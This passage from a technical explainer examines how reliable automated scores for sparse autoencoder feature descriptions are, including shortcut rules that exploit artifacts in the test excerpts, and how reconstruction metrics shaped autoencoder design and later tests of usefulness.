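| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation scores depend heavily on which excerpts are used and little on how a description is worded. For one Pythia feature, five draws of excerpts all led to almost the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Finding that descriptions agree is therefore not enough to show that their scores will agree.

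A low ICC across text collections is less worrying, because a feature may behave differently in different kinds of text. The explainer described one feature as bacterial species when it was given excerpts from the Pile, and as computer viruses when it was given code. The simulation scores were 0.87 and 0.79, so both descriptions may be right. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

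Researchers often use scores to pick out a few features for closer study, so van der Ben and colleagues also compared the ten highest-scoring features from different versions of the test. They calculated the IoU of two such lists and divided it by the value expected for random lists. For the top k of N features, that value is

k / (2N − k)

For two lists of ten from 239 features, the overlap expected by chance is 10/468, or 0.021. For simulation scores on Pythia, the overlap between draws was 0.82 times the chance level, so two lists shared less than one feature on average. The overlap between paraphrases was 28 times the chance level, equivalent to sharing about seven of the ten features.

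### What a low ICC can mean

The ICC also falls when features' scores differ less. Suppose each feature's score varies between repeated tests with a standard deviation of 0.1, or a variance of 0.01. If the features' typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the ICC is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. If their standard deviation is only 0.05, the ICC is 0.0025/0.0125, or 0.2, although the test is just as precise. Similarly, *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* explains that brain imaging researchers can raise the ICC by choosing participants whose ages differ more.

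This probably explains some of the low values for detection. Across draws, the features' detection scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.05. The test used ten active and ten inactive excerpts, so one changed answer moves a score by the same amount.

Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so there were few differences between features to measure. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable. The problem may instead lie in their version of the test, because the scorers in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs average 0.84.

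Large shifts in the average score between draws also complicate the near-zero ICCs for simulation. On Pythia, the average simulation score of all features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If each of the more than 200 features had been drawn independently, the averages would have been nearly equal, so something about each draw must have affected most features at once. Ranked by average score, the five draws came in the same order on Apertus as on Pythia.

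The version of the ICC used for draws counts such a shift as unreliability, even if every feature keeps its place relative to the others. Liljequist and colleagues call that version misleading when whole rounds of measurement shift together, and recommend also reporting one that ignores the shift. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the ICC that ignores the shift is about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. These values are still poor, which is consistent with the near-chance overlap between lists of top features.

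However, the result may not apply fully to OpenAI's original method. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as predicting an activation for every token, but in their published prompt they ask for one number per text. If they calculated the correlations from those numbers, each correlation used far less data than OpenAI's and would vary more by chance.

### Set-up against autoencoder design

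Van der Ben and colleagues also tested BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard ReLU autoencoders, and estimated how much of the variance in scores came from autoencoder design and how much from each of the four choices. Design contributed little. Its largest share, for detection on Apertus, is 11% in the main text and 15% in the detailed results. In the detailed results, the draw contributed about half of the variance in simulation scores and more than 60% in purity. The text collection contributed 60% of the variance in detection scores on Pythia and 46% on Apertus.

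These percentages add up to about 100% without including lasting differences between features, so they show the relative sizes of the five influences, not each one's share of the total variation in scores. They are approximate because the researchers did not test every combination of choices.

The study gives good reason to distrust comparisons between papers that used different set-ups, but it is weaker evidence against comparisons within one paper. Two dictionaries tested on the same text with the same explainer share those influences. Averaging over 1,000 features, as in SAEBench, also cancels out most of the random error in single features, though not a shift that affects a whole draw.

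On Pythia, the standard autoencoder averaged 0.76 on simulation and the Matryoshka autoencoder averaged 0.60, but the two scored almost the same on fuzzing. The simulation gap is too large to come only from the choice of sampled features. But averages varied by up to 0.65 between draws, so a comparison based on one draw can't show that the autoencoders' design caused the gap.

The experiments used one scorer, Gemini Flash, and one layer of each language model. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, which may have made the scores look less sensitive to wording than they are. With paraphrases by GPT-4o mini, the ICC on Pythia fell from 0.86 to 0.80 for simulation and from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity.

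### Counting marks instead of reading

Varying the set-up can't reveal a clue that every version of a test contains. Chen searched for such clues by writing rules that ignore both the description and the words of the excerpts. One is the rule that always predicts activity on the ninth token. Others use the marks in fuzzing, where the scorer judges whether marked tokens fit the description.

In an active excerpt, Neuronpedia's program marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that excerpt. In an inactive excerpt, it marks randomly chosen tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens in the active excerpts, rounded up. Since more tokens are active than reach the 30% level, inactive excerpts get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in active excerpts.

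One rule is therefore to answer "no" whenever an excerpt has the number of marks that the program gives to inactive excerpts. If that number is unknown, a second rule is to use the largest number of marks on any excerpt in the run instead. The table gives the balanced accuracy of both rules and of the language models whose answers Neuronpedia stores.

| | 500 GPT-2 features | 500 further GPT-2 features | 12 Gemma 2 features |
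|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule, told the number | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Counting rule, not told | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| Language-model scorers | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

Chen devised the rule in the second row after seeing the first set of features, then tested it unchanged on the further 500, where it again beat the scorers. The rule's lead on Gemma could be chance, because the comparison includes only 27 runs. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them by running the website's published code. The code reproduced the stored order of the excerpts in all 2,030 runs, which is strong evidence that the rebuilt marks are right.

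EleutherAI's current software contains a different clue. By default, it marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every inactive excerpt but in only 4% of active ones. A rule that checks only whether this token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.978. SAEBench's detection test has no marks, so these rules don't work on it.

### The right excerpt and the right token

OpenAI's top-and-random tests, which mix a neuron's strongest excerpts with random ones, contain another kind of clue, because the published files list the five strongest excerpts first. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen predicted an activation of 1 on every token of those five excerpts and 0 on every other token. The average correlation with the real activations was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the files, so it could not have used this clue. The result shows how high a prediction can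 score by identifying the right excerpts, without distinguishing between the tokens in them.

Chen separates this credit from the rest by splitting the correlation into two parts:

r = r₁√(1 − η²)√(1 − h²) + r₂ηh

The first part measures success within excerpts, and r₁ is the correlation between activations and predictions after each excerpt's average is subtracted from both. The second part measures success between excerpts, and r₂ is the correlation between the excerpts' average activations and average predictions. The share of the variation in activations that lies between excerpts is η², and the same share for predictions is h².

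Suppose a test has two excerpts of four tokens, and the feature is active on only one token.

| | First excerpt | Second excerpt | Within excerpts | Between excerpts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | | | |
| Prediction A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Prediction B | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.65 |

Prediction A identifies the right excerpt but not which token in it matters, yet it scores 0.38. Prediction B narrows the choice to two tokens, and most of its score comes from within the excerpt. The between-excerpt part of its score is smaller than A's because less of B's variation lies between excerpts.

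A prediction that is constant within each excerpt can score at most η. In the example, η² is 1/7, so the limit is 0.38. Across OpenAI's 400 neurons, η averages 0.288. A prediction that used only each excerpt's true average activation would therefore score higher on average than GPT-4's simulator.

A description may deserve credit for finding the right excerpts, since a good one should identify the contexts in which a feature is active. But finding those excerpts is different from predicting the feature's activity within them. Chen also ran the test with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. Jev averaged 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4. Of that lead, 0.027 came from between excerpts and only 0.010 from within them.

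### Whether the clues change conclusions

To test whether scorers rely on the marks, Chen gave each inactive excerpt the pattern of marks from an active one, so the counting rule could do no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main models used in the stored GPT-2 runs, scored 0.861 with the original marks, and the copied marks changed its score by only 0.001. Its success therefore doesn't seem to come from the marks.

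Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main scorer, may have used the position of the marks. It accepted active excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Such excerpts may be harder to judge, but the difference for Llama on the same excerpts was only about 4 points and could be due to chance. Google has withdrawn this Gemini model, so Chen could not repeat the test with new marks.

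Chen also examined a published comparison in which a Gemma dictionary of 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than one of 16,000. Replacing the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. But Llama had not reproduced the published gap even with the original marks, so this test can't confirm that the larger dictionary is better.

Descriptions clearly affect scores once the position of a feature's peak is no longer predictable. Chen cut new 64-token excerpts so that the peak could fall anywhere in them. Jev's simulations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it received the right description and 0.013 when it received another feature's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019.

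Jev had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts for the same features. A further experiment suggested that the difference between the two scores came from the length of those excerpts rather than from their being centred on the peak. With the same occurrences of each feature, 17-token excerpts scored about 0.08 higher than 64-token ones, while centring made almost no difference. Two papers that use different excerpt lengths can therefore report different simulation scores for equally good descriptions.

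The order of features changed less than the level of their scores. Jev's scores on the stored and new excerpts had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 across 49 features, and a test planned in advance did not show that the position clue had reordered them. This result is only mildly reassuring, because nobody knows how well the test would detect a real reordering. The same test never indicated harm when Chen deliberately added a position clue to new excerpts, but that clue raised scores without changing the order much. Chen concludes that the level of a score on these data is weak evidence of the description's quality, but that published orderings have not been shown to be wrong.

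### What to report with a score

Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the evaluation with several random draws before interpreting a difference between autoencoders. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the overlap between lists of top features is at least twice the chance level. Since a low ICC can also mean that the features are similar, it would help to report the typical change in a feature's score as well. They also ask every paper to state:

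- the name, size and subject matter of the text collection;
- the number of active examples and how the researchers selected them;
- the number of random draws;
- the name and version of the explainer;
- the ICC, the overlap between lists of top features, or both.

The list omits the scorer, which stayed the same throughout. Papers should name the scorer too, because Llama and Claude gave different simulation scores in the earlier tests by EleutherAI's researchers.

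Chen recommends four practices for the test data:

- Report the score of the best rule that ignores the description, calculated on the same excerpts.
- Cut excerpts at random positions, and include the start-of-text marker when calculating activations. Without it, recalculated activations had a typical correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when it was present.
- Mark inactive excerpts with the same patterns as active ones.
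- Report the within-excerpt part of simulation scores separately.

Chen treats a score as evidence about a description only if it is higher than the best of these rules achieves, and only if that advantage disappears when the scorer is given another feature's description. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 fuzzing scores don't meet this standard because the counting rule scores higher, although Llama doesn't appear to count the marks.

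## How the choice of metric shaped the research

A metric can influence research by making some methods look more successful than others. The best evidence of this is when researchers say they chose a design because of its results on a metric. A training objective that rewards what the metric measures, as in the interpretable CNNs of Zhang and colleagues, is also good evidence, though researchers may have adopted the objective and the metric for the same reason. If a line of research only came after a metric, the metric may not have influenced it at all.

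### Single units as the object of study

Network Dissection counts the concepts that single units detect, which makes the single unit the natural thing to study. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, list it among many methods that describe neurons one at a time. They argue that such methods encourage researchers to assume, without testing, that a neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behaviour and that it is representative of the whole network.

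Leavitt and Morcos cite, among other examples, a "sentiment neuron" that Alec Radford and colleagues found in a text model in 2017. When other researchers ablated it, the network's ability to detect sentiment barely changed. But Leavitt and Morcos also cite a 2019 study of language networks in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

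One proposed experiment tests whether a network relies on single units or on combinations of them. If single units matter, ablating neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and ablating the most selective neurons should cause the largest drop. If the network relies on combinations, removing the activity along a direction that represents curves should lower accuracy more than ablating the single units.

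Counting labelled units probably didn't create the focus on single units. Crowd workers were already describing single units in 2014, three years before Network Dissection, and Leavitt and Morcos trace the habit to neuroscience, where researchers had long recorded from single neurons. The metric made the habit much easier to continue, but it didn't restrict researchers to single units, since Fong and Vedaldi applied IoU to combinations of units in 2018. Leavitt and Morcos want more measurement, because looking at pictures doesn't scale and lets researchers pick flattering examples.

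### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Scores for how well a description fits a feature probably had more influence on the move from neurons to sparse autoencoders, but they did not start it. Lee Sharkey and colleagues published an interim report on using sparse autoencoders to address superposition in 2022, before OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in May 2023. Simulation scoring gave researchers a way to compare the new features with neurons. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues both made that comparison later in 2023, and the autoencoder features scored higher. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, credit these two papers with showing the method's promise and prompting much of the work that followed.

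Blind human ratings by Bricken and colleagues also strongly favoured autoencoder features, so the result would have looked impressive even without automated scoring. It more plausibly looked impressive because the field accepted ease of description as the standard of success. That standard suited sparse autoencoders, partly because rarely active features are easier to score.

### Reconstruction against sparsity

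From 2024, researchers compared new autoencoder designs mainly by how well they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. The average number of active features per token is called L0. A common measure of reconstruction is loss recovered, which uses the language model's loss, its error in predicting the next token:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − ordinary loss) / (loss with zeros − ordinary loss)

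"With zeros" means researchers replace all the activations at that point with zero. If the loss is 3 ordinarily, 11 with zeros and 3.4 with the reconstruction, then the loss recovered is 95%.

The percentage of loss recovered can make an autoencoder look better than it is, because the baseline for comparison is setting the activations to zero, which greatly worsens the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues report that their largest autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

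The trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity directly guided the new designs. Early autoencoders could not train on L0 itself, because a count changes in jumps and gives the training procedure no slope to follow. Researchers instead penalised the sum of the activations, which also makes active features weaker than they should be. Suppose a single feature should have an activation of 1, and the penalty has a weight of 1. Training then minimises

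(1 − f)² + f

The minimum is at f = 1/2, so the feature reaches only half its proper strength.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) identified this mismatch between the training penalty and L0 as a source of bias. Its Gated design decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first decision. TopK avoids the penalty by fixing the number of active features. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. It penalised L0 itself, with approximate gradients because L0 changes in jumps, so the training objective was nearly the same as the main test.

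| Design | Reconstruction at a given sparsity | Check on interpretability | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | Matches ReLU with about half the active features | 342 features rated by people | No significant difference from ReLU |
| TopK | Better than ReLU, similar to Gated | Token patterns and 61 labelled datasets | Generally better than ReLU |
| JumpReLU | Better than Gated, at least as good as TopK | 405 human ratings, and simulation scores | Similar to Gated and TopK |

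The human checks were too small to detect modest differences. In the Gated study, raters judged whether each feature was interpretable, answering "no" (0), "maybe" (1) or "yes" (2). Gated features averaged 0.13 higher than ReLU features, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. In the JumpReLU study, five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 autoencoders, giving 135 ratings for each of the three designs. With so few ratings, a gap of up to about 12 percentage points in the share of "yes" answers could be due to chance.

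The automated check on JumpReLU was much larger, with 1,000 features from each of 154 autoencoders. Average scores differed slightly between designs, but scores varied far more among features of the same design. The test was lenient because Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same excerpts it had used to write the descriptions. A description that fitted only those excerpts would still have scored well.

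These results do not show that the designs are equally interpretable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* estimated that the choice of text and excerpts affected scores far more than the autoencoder's design did, which suggests that a real difference between designs would often have been hard to see. Reconstruction gave clear rankings, so it was the easier basis for choosing a design.

Other researchers did choose on that basis. *Llama Scope* (2024), a large set of dictionaries for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, follows the TopK approach, citing its better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as well as newer metrics. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) also adopts TopK, citing better reconstruction and easier training. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off has dominated autoencoder development, while results on interpretability have often been secondary or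 inconclusive. Together with the designers' own explanations, these accounts are the strongest evidence that a metric shaped the research.

The designers knew that the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity was only a proxy for interpretability. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give each possible activation pattern its own feature. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, but it would explain nothing.

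A realistic dictionary can also have good reconstruction, few active features per token and few features that are never active, and still have a flaw that Zhang and Wang call "feature sharding". Several features write nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In one TopK dictionary, a feature for "the" and a feature for words such as "their" and "whose" had directions with a cosine similarity of 0.74. They were active 316 and 57 times in a sample but only seven times together. When Zhang and Wang added either direction where neither feature was active, the word "aim" became more likely on most of the 18 prompts.

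Ranking designs by reconstruction can give different results from ranking them by other tests. In SAEBench, with fewer than 100 active features, Matryoshka came fifth of seven designs on reconstruction, yet it did best on five of the eight metrics in the range that researchers typically use. A team that chose only by reconstruction would have rejected it. Researchers still built Matryoshka, so reconstruction was not the only consideration in designing new methods.

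### Tests of usefulness

In 2025 several groups asked whether sparse autoencoders helped with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect something, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question.

They chose features for the autoencoder probes as in SAEBench's sparse probing, by the difference in average activation, but usually used 16 or 128 features instead of one. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that used the activations directly. A person choosing a method would try several and keep the best, so the researchers imitated that:

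1. Train all the ordinary probes and pick the one with the highest AUC on validation data.
2. Add the autoencoder probes to the candidates and pick again.
3. Compare the two choices on test data that played no part in the selection.

With plenty of balanced data, the second choice was an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. This can happen because a method sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck.

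The researchers had expected autoencoders to help more in difficult conditions, where a small set of meaningful features might stop a classifier from learning accidental patterns in the data. They therefore reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and mislabeled up to half the training examples. Autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve results on average at any setting. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, such as by being in another language, the autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

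Among autoencoders of the same size, the less sparse ones, which have more active features, made better probes. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for practical tasks.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on one safety task. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether probes could detect harmful intent in kinds of user prompts unlike the training examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the activations. The team announced that this and parallel work had led it to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

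Seven of the post's eight authors had also worked on the Gated design, so people who had improved the reconstruction trade-off changed direction after testing usefulness. This is unusually clear evidence that a test affected what a laboratory worked on. However, the two negative results are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda contributed to both. In the discussion below the post, a team member said the probing result was only one reason for the change, along with failed attempts at other tasks, the method's known defects, and the narrowness of its few successes.

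Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in the same discussion that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not the main claims about autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect list of the concepts in a model's activations might not produce better classifiers than an ordinary probe. The team member replied that a large gap still counts against autoencoders, because it suggests that they have not found the right concepts.

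Marks's argument makes poor classification weaker evidence of poor features, but it does not make autoencoders more useful for classification. He thinks a fairer test would have people decide which features a classifier may use, because they would draw on what the features mean. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar test on three tasks, using a language model to rank features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the third seemed to need all eight. Descriptions can therefore help somewhat in choosing features, but three tasks are too few to tell how often.

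Another practical test is steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs so that its output expresses a chosen concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that even simple baselines steered language models better than sparse autoencoders did. To produce text with and without a given concept, the benchmark prompts a model to answer an instruction either normally or in a way that includes the concept.

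The way researchers choose features accounts for at least part of that gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure. On the same benchmark, the autoencoders came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. The autoencoders evidently contained useful directions that the earlier comparison had not used. But relying on supervision gives up some of the appeal of autoencoders, which learn their features without labels.

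All of these tests start from a concept that researchers already have in mind. In a 2026 paper that Zhang and Wang cite, Kenny Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts. If discovery is their main use, the quality of descriptions matters more, because a person who doesn't know what to look for has to rely on the descriptions.

### Labels, cost and released tools

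Practical constraints also influenced these choices. Researchers can check whether a feature matches a known concept only if someone has labelled examples of that concept, and Karvonen and colleagues note that their label-based tests cover a small fraction of each dictionary. Anyone with a dictionary and some text can measure reconstruction without labels or a judge. This may explain its popularity better than any belief that it measured interpretability.

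Time and money also limit which scores become common. Karvonen and colleagues required every SAEBench evaluation to run automatically, which rules out human raters, and to finish within one to two hours per autoencoder. Yes-or-no tests with language models as judges may also have spread mainly because they are inexpensive.

Shared tools influence later studies. For their tests on changed data, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a dictionary of 131,000 features because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of it. Neuronpedia also hosts SAEBench's results. EleutherAI's open-source library, delphi, has default methods for choosing and marking excerpts, and the flaws in those methods carry over to studies that use them.

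Released dictionaries have a similar effect. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments on JumpReLU dictionaries from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and repeated the core results with TopK dictionaries from Llama Scope. Their negative results therefore apply to designs that had done well on reconstruction. A design that nobody had released in a convenient form was unlikely to be tested.

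Laboratories' goals may also have led researchers to both autoencoders and reconstruction as a metric. According to Marks, many people valued autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety", the hope of listing everything a model computes and checking it for danger. A list that leaves out much of the model's activity cannot be complete, so anyone with that hope has good reason to care about reconstruction.

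### Metrics without an agreed goal

Zhang and Wang argue that the field kept adding metrics without first agreeing on what a dictionary is for. The original aim was for each feature to have one meaning, which does not explain why properties of the whole dictionary matter, such as reconstruction, unused features and overlap between features. Zhang and Wang compare the added metrics to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers added to make their model of the planets fit observations.

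Zhang and Wang propose finding a set of basic units in which people can explain a model's behaviour. Ideally, each feature would stand for one concept and each concept would have one feature. If the dictionary has fewer features than concepts, it must leave concepts out or combine several in one feature. If it has more, some features must go unused or duplicate others. They also require that few features be active at once, because people can't follow an explanation with a thousand terms.

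This clarifies why researchers should measure duplication and coverage as well as descriptions. It is harder to apply to a real language model, because nobody has a complete list of the model's concepts or knows how finely to divide them. Zhang and Wang acknowledge this problem and still rely on proxies, including DAME, which uses a language model as the judge.

Even researchers who shared a goal would still have to compromise. In SAEBench, activating more features at once improved reconstruction, but activating fewer often made the features easier for people to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine their eight metrics into one score, because users have different priorities and any weighting would be arbitrary. Someone who wants to remove a bias from a classifier may reasonably prefer a different dictionary from someone looking for unexpected concepts.

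Imperfect scores can also be useful while the goal remains unsettled. People could not have inspected every neuron that OpenAI scored, or compared all the autoencoders in SAEBench by hand. Automatic scores also helped expose the weaknesses of reconstruction as a guide. Karvonen and colleagues compared the results of several flawed tests on the same autoencoders and found that larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but often separated concepts less well.
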